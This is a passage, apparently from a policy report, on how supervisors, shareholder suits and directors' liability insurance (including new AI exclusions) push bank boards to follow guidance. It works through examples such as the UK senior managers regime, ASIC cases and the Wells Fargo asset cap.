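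Contested bans can take many years to resolve. The FDIC banned and fined a bank executive in 2020, and in May 2023 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the agency had applied the wrong test for whether his conduct caused the harm. Orrick (2026) reports that the FDIC has since reaffirmed its findings, which include approving a loan transaction without the required financial analysis and giving false information. A ban ends a banking career whether or not insurance covers the legal costs, so the threat of one may still worry a director who wants to sit on other boards.

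The OCC and FDIC rule of November 2026 makes some of these cases harder to bring because its narrower definition of an unsafe practice applies to individuals as well as banks. Supervisors can still bring cases based on a violation of law or a breach of fiduciary duty. The agencies explained in the Federal Register that they left those grounds unchanged.

### Britain's senior managers regime

After the 2008 crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers, who could often say that a decision had been someone else's job or the work of a committee. Parliament responded with the senior managers regime, which began in March 2016. Each senior manager of a bank needs the regulators' approval and has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what that person is in charge of. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority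 (FCA), which supervises their treatment of customers and markets, jointly run the regime.

The statement matters because of the duty of responsibility. If a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulators can act against the senior manager in charge of that area if that manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove they had behaved properly, but moved the burden of proof to the regulators before that provision took effect.

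Among outside directors, the regime treats only the chair of the board and the chairs of its main committees as senior managers, though conduct rules apply to the others. The duty depends on a breach by the bank, so guidance again has an indirect effect. A manager who had read the regulator's guidance and done nothing would probably struggle to argue that doing nothing was reasonable.

Few cases have followed. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined a former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the main supplier was ready for the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. The second case is close to what the regime's designers had in mind, but it concerned an executive, and the fine came five years after the move.

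A low number of cases could mean managers have become more careful or regulators rarely enforce the rules. The PRA favored the first explanation in its 2020 evaluation. About 95 percent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behavior. But the firms were answering their own supervisor, and the survey did not measure whether they took fewer bad risks.

In July 2025 the government announced that it wanted to halve the regime's burden on firms. It proposed requiring advance approval for fewer appointments and replacing firms' annual certification of less senior staff with lighter rules. The proposals kept the duty of responsibility, so ministers were objecting mainly to the cost of administration.

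### Australia

Australia's companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can take the directors of any company to court for breaching their duty of care, whether or not the company has failed or its shareholders have complained. American authorities lack this power outside banking. ASIC can ask for fines and for orders barring people from managing companies.

In 2011, a court found that directors of Centro, a shopping center group, had breached their duty by approving accounts that misclassified large short-term debts. They had relied on management and the auditors, but the judge held that directors must read and understand the accounts themselves. The outside directors received no fine or ban, so the finding was their main punishment.

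ASIC later brought a case that dealt more directly with warnings. In December 2022 it sued eleven former directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino operator. It alleged that they had not paid enough attention to the risk of money laundering and had let the company deepen its dealings with people reportedly linked to crime. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial began in February 2025. One accepted a fine of A$180,000 and an 18-month ban from managing companies, and the other a fine of A$60,000 and a nine-month ban. The seven outside directors contested the case.

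Banks have also been subject to the Financial Accountability Regime since March 2024, and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Unlike the British regime, it covers every director. Directors and senior executives must take reasonable steps to prevent problems that would damage the company's financial soundness. If they fail to, the company must cut their deferred bonuses, and the banking supervisor can disqualify them. The threat of a bonus cut mostly affects executives, since outside directors usually earn fixed fees.

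### Do bankers take fewer risks when their own money is at stake?

The best historical evidence that personal liability changes behavior comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of marriage law and banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Shareholders of national banks, including managers who owned shares, could lose more than they had invested if the bank failed. Under the old marriage law, much of a wife's property became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. New laws protected the property of women who married after the laws took effect, which reduced how much a newly married banker's family could lose.

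Two bankers in similar jobs could therefore face different losses depending on when they had married. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing loans that borrowers could not repay. They lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The difference was greatest where the wife was relatively wealthy, as we would expect if the protected money was the cause.

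The design is strong because legislators did not change marriage law to influence banking. Bankers who married later could still differ from those who married earlier in ways that affected their lending. The managers in the study also ran their banks day to day and owned part of them. A modern outside director has a much smaller stake, usually has insurance and decides few loans, so the same threat may have less effect.

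Koch and Okamura looked for a similar response to the FDIC's suits. They found that commercial banks that failed after mid-2012 held more cash and relied more on deposits than the banks whose directors had faced claims, and concluded that boards had become more cautious. The evidence for this is weak, because the economy was recovering by then, so banks may have changed their funding for other reasons, and there was no comparison group of banks free from the threat of suits.

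### Does liability drive away good directors?

Bankers argue that the threat of a suit discourages capable people from serving. American Banker's *Liability Concerns Impede Director Recruitment At Banks* (2014) describes the worry that local business leaders would refuse board seats for fear of paying out of their own pockets. The FDIC had by then filed at least 90 suits since the crisis. A 2014 survey by the American Association of Bank Directors, which Koch and Okamura cite, gives the argument some support, finding that at 19 of 80 banks a director had resigned or a candidate had declined because of personal liability.

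The survey shows that the fear was real, but it doesn't show that boards became worse. The association represents directors, and a bank counted toward the 19 if a single person had turned it down. Nobody measured whether the people who stayed away were better than those who replaced them. Some may have left because they lacked the time or knowledge to check what management told them, in which case the bank may have lost little. The fear also seems larger than the financial risk, because insurers paid much of the settlements, though a defendant may still spend years in court and lose other board seats.

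The same objection helped stop an attempt to turn guidance for boards into binding standards. In 2023 the FDIC proposed enforceable governance standards for banks with at least $10 billion in assets, which made up 57 of the 3,012 banks it supervised. Opponents, including Travis Hill, who became the FDIC's acting chairman in 2025, said the standards would discourage people from serving as directors. Better Markets, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation, replied in *Bank Directors Must Be Held Accountable* (2025) that finding qualified directors was worth the cost, but did not estimate that cost. The FDIC withdrew the proposal in March 2025.

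Critics also say that frightened directors and managers produce paperwork to protect themselves. The British government's plan to simplify the senior managers regime suggests that it sees some truth in this. Freeman inferred, for example, that SVB's officers had hired outside advisers to make their decisions look legitimate. But the advice did not protect them, because she compared it with what the bank then did. A regulator or judge who makes that comparison gives people less reason to collect advice they do not intend to follow.

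## Do insurers make boards follow guidance?

Lawsuits worry directors less when someone else will pay. When someone sues the directors of an American company, the company usually pays first, its directors' liability insurer covers much of what the company can't or doesn't pay, and the directors pay whatever is left. Insurers therefore lose money when boards oversee badly, which should give them a reason to ask for better oversight, but they have rarely done so. Several have responded to AI by restricting their cover.

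### Who pays when directors are sued

Indemnification is the company's payment of a director's legal costs and, where the law allows, damages. Section 145 of the Delaware Code, *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023), gives companies broad power to do this but treats derivative suits separately. A company cannot indemnify a director who acted in bad faith, or repay what a director gives the company to settle a derivative suit (*Legal and Practical Limits on Indemnification and Advancement in Delaware Corporate Entities*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018). Delaware judges call such a repayment circular, since the company would be paying itself. Companies have also refused to advance legal costs to people who had left before the suit began, arguing that it did not concern their service.

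These limits on indemnification matter for suits over the duty of oversight, which are derivative and allege bad faith. Insurance covers most of what the company cannot indemnify. The Delaware statute lets a company insure its directors against such liabilities, so Boeing's insurers could fund its directors' 2021 settlement. Settling also helps directors because they usually admit nothing and no judge finds bad faith.

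The part of a policy that covers directors for such losses is called Side A. Companies often buy it separately, and it pays without requiring directors to bear part of the loss first. Blank Rome's *Del. Passes Legislation Approving Use of Captive Insurance for Non-Indemnifiable D&O Loss* reported that the price of separate Side A policies had soared before 2022. That year Delaware's legislature confirmed that companies could use a captive insurer, one that the company owns or funds (McDermott and Fehling, 2022, *Delaware Corporations May Use Captives to Insure Non-Indemnifiable Loss*). A company can now use its own insurer to do something close to what the judges called circular.

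### How often directors pay for themselves

Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, looked for every case from 1980 through 2005 in which an outside director of a public company, meaning one with no management job, had personally paid damages or legal costs. Because public records often don't show who funded a settlement, they also interviewed senior people at 91 law firms, eight insurers and seven insurance brokers. They found thirteen cases, although shareholders filed 3,239 federal securities suits between 1991 and 2004 alone.

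Ten of the thirteen cases concerned failures of oversight. The only one in which directors paid after a trial was *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, and even there they paid little. Insurance covered $10 million of the $23.5 million settlement, and the family that controlled the buyer paid the rest. The family asked each director to give about $135,000 to charity, and the chief executive made the donation for several who would have struggled to afford it.

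The largest payments followed the huge frauds at WorldCom, a telephone company, and Enron, an energy company. Twelve outside directors of WorldCom paid $24.75 million in 2005. Ten outside directors of Enron paid $13 million, set at a tenth of what they had made by selling shares while the fraud inflated the price. Some Enron directors also contributed to a separate $1.5 million settlement with the Department of Labor over employees' pensions. In smaller cases, the company had often neglected its insurance. Baldwin-United sold directors' liability policies but had not bought one for its own board, so its directors paid their own lawyers.

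Black and colleagues concluded that a well-insured director was at serious risk only in a "perfect storm" of conditions. The company must be insolvent, so that it cannot indemnify anyone, and the likely damages must exceed its insurance. The shareholders must also have a strong claim, typically under section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes directors liable for false statements in documents used to sell shares unless they prove they were careful. The people most at fault must also be rich enough to be worth pursuing.

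One of the thirteen cases does not fit this pattern and is closer to a Delaware oversight suit. Directors of Fuqua Industries faced a derivative suit over a deal with a related company. Fuqua was solvent, but it could pay only their legal costs, not their damages, and its insurer had gone bankrupt. Some of the outside directors paid to settle. A company's solvency does not protect its directors from a derivative settlement if the insurance fails.

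Later evidence changes the count but not the general picture. Peregrine Systems, a software company, was one of the thirteen because its directors were already paying lawyers. In 2009 six former directors settled for $55.95 million, much of it probably from personal assets, according to Mondaq (2009). Klausner, Hegland and Goforth (2013), in *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions*, found that outside directors had contributed to 13 of 660 settlements, or 2 percent, in suits filed from 2000 to 2005. They found no such payments in suits filed from 2006 to 2010, though 18 percent of those were still pending. The 13 settlements overlap with the earlier thirteen cases, so the two counts cannot be added.

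Insurers paid the whole settlement in 58 percent of the later cases for which Klausner and colleagues had data, and part of it in another 28 percent. Officers are often protected even when a regulator has found serious misconduct. In 60 pairs of cases about the same conduct, the SEC had fined an officer or barred one from running public companies, but an officer contributed to the shareholders' settlement in only five.

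Black and colleagues did not try to count payments by bank directors, which were much more common. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, reviewed 82 FDIC settlements with directors and officers of failed banks (The D&O Diary, 2014). Individuals paid something personally in 39 of them, or 48 percent, for a total of at least $42 million. The study combined directors with officers, so it doesn't show how often outside directors paid. Still, bank directors have more reason than most directors to care about the terms of their insurance.

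### The insurer as a private regulator

In theory an insurer can do part of a supervisor's job. It can question a company before selling a policy, charge more if the answers are poor, and attach conditions or exclusions. A condition requires the company to do something, such as install sprinklers, to get or keep its cover. An exclusion removes some kind of claim from the policy, which leaves the loss with the company or its directors but doesn't require the board to change what the company does.

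Insurers also have some advantages over regulators. They pay when their advice is bad, so they have a reason to get it right, and they can drop a customer without proving it broke a law. If boards followed guidance because underwriters, who decide whether to sell a policy and at what price, asked about it, guidance could influence companies that no examiner visits.

Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, two law professors, tested this theory by interviewing 41 specialists in the business between late 2004 and early 2006 (*Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, 2007). Twenty-one were underwriters from fourteen companies. The others included brokers, actuaries, lawyers and the corporate managers who buy the policies.

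The underwriters tried to charge badly governed companies more, which is some support for the theory. But they cared less about formal features, such as how many directors were independent, than about what they called "culture" and "character". This suggests that a board could not lower its premium much by adopting the committees and policies that guidance tends to recommend.

Baker and Griffith's *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) found that insurers did not monitor companies' governance after selling them a policy, or control legal costs after a suit began. The D&O Diary, reviewing their later book on the subject, adds that the price of insurance did not change what companies did. Premiums were a tiny part of most companies' costs, and risky companies paid only slightly more than safe ones.

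Baker and Griffith relied on interviews, which was sensible because premiums and policy limits are not public. But they found their interviewees through industry leaders and then the interviewees' own contacts, so the sample may lean toward one part of the industry. They did not measure whether following a regulator's guidance affected a company's premium, or whether boards changed their practices to get cover. Their evidence mainly shows that insurers were not trying to supervise boards in the mid-2000s.

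Baker and Griffith blame the executives who choose the policy, because they want protection for themselves rather than an insurer that watches them. Shareholders might prefer a stricter policy, but they do not choose it. Verstein (2022), in *Changing Guards*, blames the long relationship between insurer and company. An insurer that pays for a scandal can recover the money through higher premiums over the following years, so it has little need to prevent the scandal. He proposes that the law require companies to change insurers periodically, so that insurers could not count on those later premiums.

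Both explanations could be right. If Verstein's is the main one, an insurer should become stricter when it faces a loss too large to recover later. Climate change offers a partial test. *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors* (2023), which draws on interviews with industry experts, reports that directors' liability insurers were starting to monitor how their customers govern climate risk. It says they did so because climate change, unlike ordinary mismanagement, threatens the insurance industry's own finances. This is the best evidence against Baker and Griffith's gloomy conclusion, but the practice was only beginning, and interviews cannot show how many boards it affected.

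Insurers of banks also cannot see examiners' findings, which are confidential. In 2005 the federal banking agencies reminded banks that they could not disclose their supervisory ratings to insurers, some of which had been asking for them on applications for directors' liability insurance. An underwriter can ask whether a bank has a risk committee, but not what examiners think of it. Insurers therefore could not have used the supervisors' May 2022 letter to SVB's board to raise the bank's premium or demand changes.

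### Why some other insurers demand more

Insurance Journal (2007) noted that property and workers' compensation insurers make their cover depend on steps to prevent losses, and asked why directors' liability insurers do not. The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D&O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors* (2006) describes outsiders asking the same question and comparing insurers with banks, which attach covenants to their loans.

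Cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and data breaches, is a closer comparison because no general law specifies exactly how most American companies must secure their computers. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers began asking applicants for specific controls. The best known is multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Security agencies had recommended it for years. An applicant without it might now pay more, get less cover or be refused.

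Companies could also lose their cover for giving false answers. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the company had wrongly said it used multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to give up the policy. Its cover had come to depend on following a recommendation that had no legal force.

This shows that insurers can turn security advice into a requirement, but it is weaker evidence that companies became safer. Companies were tightening their security for other reasons in the same years, and an applicant can turn on a control to satisfy the application form while leaving gaps elsewhere. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare breaches at similar companies that faced different insurance terms, and insurers hold most of that information.

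The two markets developed differently for several reasons. Hackers attack thousands of companies every year, so a cyber insurer quickly learns which missing controls lead to claims. Suits over bad oversight are much rarer, take years to settle, and may depend on a single set of board minutes. A cyber insurer can check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, and can often test its systems from outside. Checking whether directors challenged the chief executive is much harder. A cyber policy also mostly protects the company, while the people who choose a directors' policy are among those it protects.

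Supervisory guidance includes both specific and more general advice. Insurers could plausibly ask about a limit on property loans or a yearly test of a liquidity plan, because the answer is a number or a date. "Effective challenge" of a model, the central idea of the old guidance on model risk, would be much harder to write into a policy.

### What bank policies leave out

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, many banks' directors' liability policies contained a regulatory exclusion, which removed coverage for claims brought by bank regulators. An insurer used one to avoid paying on a $15 million policy covering First Republic Bank of Dallas. Only $1 million of insurance remained, and it went toward a $23 million settlement with the FDIC, according to press reports that Black and colleagues cite. Directors who were paying their own legal fees were under pressure to settle even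 if they might have won.

In the crisis that began in 2008, insurers tried to reach the same result with less direct wording. Most policies have an "insured versus insured" exclusion, which keeps a company from collecting insurance money by suing its own directors. Insurers argued that the exclusion covered the FDIC's suits because the FDIC was standing in for the failed bank. Some had added language about people acting "on behalf of" the insured to strengthen this argument. According to Arni and colleagues, nearly every court that considered the new language ruled for the FDIC, and an appeals court reversed the one exception.

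Insurers also lost when they argued that bad lending decisions were not covered because the policy excluded unpaid loans from its definition of a loss. They generally won only where the exclusion named a "receiver", as policies from the small insurer BancInsure did, so a bank's directors could lose their cover for an FDIC suit because of that one word.

In October 2013, the FDIC warned banks in *Director and Officer Liability Insurance Policies, Exclusions, and Indemnification* that exclusions were becoming more common, and urged every director to ask which ones were new and how much personal exposure each created. It thought weak cover would make good directors harder to recruit. A lawyer's article on JD Supra called the advice good but self-serving, because a regulatory exclusion cuts off one of the FDIC's own sources of recovery when a bank fails.

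The letter also repeated a federal rule that a bank or its holding company may not buy insurance that pays civil money penalties for its directors, officers or employees, even if the director reimburses the bank for the cost of that cover. The ban rests on section 18(k) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act and the FDIC's rules on indemnification, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Golden Parachute and Indemnification Payments* (2023). When Black and colleagues wrote, the SEC had a similar practice of insisting that people who settled penalty cases pay the penalty themselves.

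The policy seems to be that insurance should compensate a failed bank's creditors but not soften a punishment. A money penalty therefore deters directors more than a larger damages claim that insurers will pay. But such penalties affect directors' attention to guidance only indirectly, because supervisors cannot fine them for departing from guidance alone.

Whether exclusions make directors more careful is less clear. A regulatory exclusion exposes diligent and careless boards equally, and the insurer does not offer to remove it in return for better lending controls. The FDIC's letter advised directors to study their policies, which might lead them to buy more cover or resign instead of improving the bank. Insurers currently have little reason to ask more of boards, since bank failures are rare. The FDIC recovered $4.375 million from claims against directors and officers in 2025, according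 to its *2025 Professional Liability Program Annual Report*.

### AI exclusions

Insurers used to cover AI mostly by accident, because older policies did not mention it. A cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI system, for example. Fenwick, a law firm, reports that insurers are now adding explicit AI terms, which more often exclude coverage than provide it.

The broadest known exclusion for directors' liability comes from Berkley, an American insurer. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes it as intended for policies covering directors and officers, professional mistakes, and managers of employee benefit plans. It bars claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to Policyholder Pulse, a blog for insurance buyers, it also bars claims over a company's statements about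 AI, alleged violations of AI laws, and any demand or regulatory requirement to investigate, monitor or respond to AI risks.

The last of these bears directly on guidance. If a regulator told a company to monitor an AI system and a claim followed, the insurer could refuse to pay even if the directors had cooperated, so cooperating would gain the company nothing under its policy.

Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, which could include much ordinary software. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) asks whether such definitions include chatbots or tools that complete documents, and whether the company or the insurer could know in advance. The failed bank cases suggest that courts may interpret unclear exclusions in favor of coverage, but a director would have to pay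 for a lawyer while the court decided.

Suppose shareholders sue the board of a solvent company for ignoring warnings about an AI system, and the case survives a motion to dismiss. Because the suit is derivative, the company cannot reimburse the directors for what they contribute to a settlement. If every layer of their insurance has an exclusion like Berkley's, the insurers will not pay either. The directors would then have to pay their share themselves even though the company is solvent, which would put them in the position of those at Fuqua. A separate Side A policy without the exclusion, or a captive insurer, could still protect them, so a well-advised board would probably look for one of these before changing how it oversees AI.

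Several large insurers have written restrictions on AI claims. Rough Notes' *AI Exclusions* lists AIG, Berkley, Chubb, Great American and QBE. AIG and Chubb together collected more than half of the premiums for the first layer of directors' cover when Baker and Griffith did their interviews. But insurers don't necessarily put the wording they have written into policies, and there are no reliable public figures on how many directors' policies contain it. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* says exclusions are beginning to appear in directors' policies and related types of policy, but only a few insurers have introduced absolute exclusions.

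The same article reports that cyber insurers have so far kept covering AI-related attacks because they see faster phishing and fake videos as versions of risks they already insure. They can price those risks using years of claims. Insurers have almost no claims history for boards that failed to oversee AI, which may be why some exclude that risk instead of asking about it.

Three exclusions that took effect in January 2026 are easy to confuse with these, but they apply to commercial general liability insurance. Verisk, whose ISO division writes standard forms that many American insurers use, issued them. General liability policies pay when a company's business injures someone, damages property or, for example, defames a person. They do not normally cover shareholders' suits against directors. Insure Your Agent gives the form numbers and says insurers can choose whether to use the exclusions.

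| Form | What it removes from a general liability policy |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Claims over generative AI for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Claims over generative AI for personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Claims over generative AI under cover for products and completed work |

Boards may still care about these forms. If a chatbot's advice injured a customer and the general liability insurer refused to pay, the company would bear the loss, and its shareholders might blame the directors.

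### Insurance written for AI

As some insurers withdraw, others sell policies specifically for AI risks. According to National Law Review, these include Armilla, a start-up that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, and the reinsurer Munich Re. Both assess a system technically before insuring its performance. An insurer that does this can refuse to cover a poorly tested model or charge more for it, so this market fits the theory of insurers as private regulators better than directors' liability insurance does.

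But the conditions mainly concern the product. An insurer covering a chatbot's accuracy wants to know its error rate and whether the company will notice if it rises. It has less reason to ask whether the directors receive reports on dangerous capabilities or could stop a release. Such a policy could improve testing at a company whose board pays no attention to AI.

Frontier AI developers are especially hard to insure. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks with help from the broker Aon, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright suit by authors. An insurer that covers only a small part of a developer's possible losses has little power over the developer's board, and a developer that dislikes the terms can fund its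 own reserve or captive insurer instead.

Almost any claim against an AI developer's board would arise from developing AI, so the developer would have to refuse an exclusion like Berkley's or accept a directors' policy that covered very little. The exclusion is more likely at the much larger number of companies that only use AI, whose directors may not notice it when the policy is renewed.

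## When does it pay a board to comply?

Insurers rarely ask boards to follow guidance, shareholders rarely win suits over it, and outside directors seldom pay anything themselves, so the main financial pressure comes from the supervisor. A board that thought only about money would compare the cost of following the guidance with the possible cost of supervisory action for ignoring it.

### A worked example

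Suppose a supervisor publishes guidance that recommends better risk controls. Complying costs the bank C, after subtracting whatever it gains from the better controls. If the bank does nothing, the supervisor escalates with probability p, and escalation costs the bank F, including fines, lost business and the repairs it would then have to make anyway. The bank gains by complying when C is less than p times F.

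If complying costs $60 million (C) and ignoring the guidance carries a 10 percent chance (p) of a $200 million penalty (F), the expected cost of ignoring it is $20 million. On average, the bank does better by ignoring the guidance as long as p is below 30 percent.

A supervisor can make complying the cheaper choice by escalating more often or by making escalation more costly for the bank. If p rises to 40 percent, the expected cost of ignoring the guidance is $80 million. If p stays at 10 percent but escalation means a growth limit that costs the bank $1 billion, the expected cost is $100 million. With a penalty that large, complying is cheaper whenever p is above 6 percent. But supervisors may hesitate to use a very severe penalty, so raising F can lower p.

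Delay lowers the expected cost of ignoring guidance. Suppose p is 40 percent, but the $200 million penalty arrives five years later and the bank discounts future costs by 8 percent a year. The penalty's present value is about $136 million, so its expected cost is only $54 million. Slow escalation can therefore offset more frequent escalation.

| What changes ($ millions) | C | p | F | p × F | Cheaper choice |
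|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 10% | 200 | 20 | Ignore |
| Escalation is more likely | 60 | 40% | 200 | 80 | Comply |
| Escalation brings a growth limit | 60 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | Comply |
| Escalation is more likely but takes five years | 60 | 40% | 136 | 54 | Ignore |

The board counts harm to outsiders only if fines or lawsuits pass the losses back to the bank. Suppose that ignoring the guidance also exposes the bank's customers to a 5 percent chance of losing $3 billion. Their expected loss is $150 million, two and a half times the cost of complying, but in the starting case the board still compares $60 million with $20 million.

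The expected cost to one director is much smaller. A 2 percent chance of a $5 million award has an expected cost of $100,000. If insurance covers 95 percent of the award, the director's share of that expected cost is $5,000. That might be reason enough to spend a few more hours reading the board papers, but probably not to fight the chief executive.

### Growth limits and capital charges

A large bank can often absorb a fine because it pays only once. A growth limit stops a bank from getting bigger, so it costs the bank more each year that rivals expand. A capital charge makes the bank fund more of its business with shareholders' money, which costs more than borrowing. Both usually last until the supervisor is satisfied. Once either is in place, every month of delay is sure to cost the bank money, so the board can no longer put off compliance in the hope that the supervisor won't escalate.

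American regulators imposed a small growth limit on Wells Fargo in 2016. Large banks must write a "living will", a plan for an orderly bankruptcy. In an April letter, the Federal Reserve (2016) and the FDIC told Wells Fargo that its plan had deficiencies and that they might restrict its growth or demand more capital if it did not fix them. By December, four other banks had fixed their deficient plans, but Wells Fargo had not, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016).

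The regulators then barred Wells Fargo from setting up international bank entities or buying nonbank businesses. If it did not fix the plan by the end of March, they would freeze the size of its nonbank and broker-dealer businesses, and after two years they could make it sell assets (CNN, 2016). The bank fixed the plan, and the regulators lifted the limits in April 2017, about four months after imposing them (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017).

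This fits the calculation, since the penalty rose on known dates and the bank acted quickly. But Wells Fargo only had to correct a document, which is much easier than changing how a whole bank manages risk. The four other banks fixed their plans under the threat of the limit alone.

### Wells Fargo before the asset cap

Wells Fargo's larger failure began in its branches, where employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' permission. Three authorities fined the bank $185 million for this in September 2016. The bank later estimated that employees had opened 3.5 million such accounts, which had produced about $6.1 million in fees.

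*The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee that the committee never formally adopted, describes years of warnings to the bank from its supervisors. In 2009 the OCC told the bank to build a company-wide system for monitoring complaints. The bank had not fully done so seven years later, and the OCC took no formal action until the 2016 scandal. In November 2013 a memorandum of understanding with the Federal Reserve gave the board 60 days to produce a plan for managing risk. The Fed rejected the first plan and did not approve one until December 2014.

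In October 2016, the Federal Reserve lowered its assessment of how the bank managed compliance, blaming the "inability of the board to oversee" the necessary changes. It left the bank's overall rating unchanged because the bank's financial risks looked sound. A year later it issued a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA), again criticizing the board.

A board doing this calculation would have concluded that p was low, because supervisors had warned Wells Fargo only in private for eight years. The first serious public penalty was a fine smaller than the F in the worked example, while rebuilding the bank's controls was far more expensive. McGraw Hill's *After the Scandal* (2025) cites estimates that the bank later spent $2.5 billion a year more on controls than it had in 2018.

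There is no evidence that the directors made this calculation, and they may not have known enough to make it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank's weak risk framework kept reports of serious compliance breakdowns from reaching the board. OCC examiners also failed to follow the agency's policy on telling the board what they had asked managers to fix.

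### Wells Fargo under the asset cap

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The cap would last until the bank adopted approved plans for its board and risk management and an outside reviewer checked the results. Every director had to sign the order. The bank agreed to replace four directors, and the Federal Reserve wrote to each current director that the board had not met the regulator's expectations.

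Wells Fargo badly underestimated the cost of the Fed's asset cap. The bank said the order could cut its 2018 profit by up to $400 million, according to MediaPost's *Wells Fargo To Take A Hit On Growth As Fed Scolds It*. Levitt (2025) reports in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* that executives thought they could meet the conditions in about a year. Investors were more worried at first, and the shares fell 10 to 15 percent relative to other banks, according to a professor interviewed in InsuranceNewsNet's *What’s next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends*.

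The cap got the leaders' attention immediately, but many of them focused on getting it lifted. The bank sent its first plans in April 2018, and the Federal Reserve found them so "materially incomplete" that it could not evaluate them. One director, Ted Craver, suggested in an email that the bank had perhaps rushed them to meet the requirement. In January 2019, Federal Reserve staff noted that leaders still treated lifting the cap as the main goal and were shaping the repairs around it. The Federal Reserve rejected the second set of plans that March. In April the chief risk officer, Amanda Norton, told colleagues she was hearing that bank staff were cutting corners on a basic part of the work.

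Many property lenders had likewise chosen the easiest way to satisfy examiners after the 2006 guidance. A large F gives a board a strong reason to satisfy the supervisor, but that improves risk management only if the supervisor can tell good repairs from bad ones. In this case the Federal Reserve could tell the difference, and it kept the cap in place.

The board was slow to pressure the chief executive, Tim Sloan. It awarded him a $2 million bonus for 2018, the year the cap began. He announced his resignation in March 2019, two weeks after OCC officials told directors that he was reluctant to hold senior executives accountable.

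In March 2020, House Democrats and Republicans published separate staff reports, and both concluded that the board had failed to hold management accountable. *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), by the House Financial Services Committee Republicans, put more blame on Obama-era regulators for acting too slowly, and argued that the bank was badly managed rather than too big to manage. The Democrats blamed the regulators' reliance on confidential letters and wanted regulators to have stronger powers.

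Elizabeth Duke, who chaired the parent company's board, and James Quigley, who chaired the bank's, resigned days later. Both defended their work at a House Financial Services Committee hearing that month, transcribed in *Holding Wells Fargo Accountable* (2021). Duke testified that they had questioned managers about the orders every month, but that a board "cannot supplant management". Quigley pointed out that the bank had more than doubled its compliance staff since the end of 2017, adding more than 3,300 employees.

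Charles Scharf, an outsider who became chief executive in October 2019, hired thousands more people to oversee risk. Executives had to present each repair to a panel that scored it from 1 to 100, and redo the work if the score was too low. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on March 5, 2026.

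Levitt estimates that the bank missed about $36 billion in profits, assuming it would otherwise have grown in line with its main rivals. If the bank also spent an extra $2.5 billion on repairs in each of the seven years, the repairs cost $17.5 billion and escalation cost $53.5 billion in total. A board that knew these figures in advance would have expected to save money by making the repairs early if it thought the chance of such a cap was above about one in three. Nobody could have known them, because the Federal Reserve had never imposed such a cap.

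The $36 billion is also uncertain. Wells Fargo might have grown more slowly than its rivals anyway, according to InvestmentNews' 2020 article *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard*. Scharf once called the cap "not a material limitation" at the time, because of trends in deposits and loan demand, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*. But the bank's large American peers increased their assets by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent from the end of 2017 to early 2025, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*.

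The bank also faced pressures besides the cap. In April 2018 the CFPB fined it $1 billion, and the OCC took the power to approve its senior executives and directors. Congress held hearings, and the repairs sped up only under a new chief executive. The cap may have contributed to that change of leadership, but we can't tell whether it would have happened anyway.

The cap's long duration also has more than one explanation. Campbell, in *Wells shed its asset cap*, quotes the analyst Karen Petrou, who argued that if the bank kept failing to comply, supervisors should have raised the penalty to force faster action. The bank and the Federal Reserve also spent months disagreeing about what it meant to "adopt and implement" a repair. And the cap ended under an administration that wanted lighter regulation, so the date does not by itself prove that the repairs were complete. House Financial Services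 Committee Democrats responded to the decision to lift the cap with a letter listing penalties and alleged misconduct at the bank, including a $35 million SEC fine over its treatment of investment clients.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

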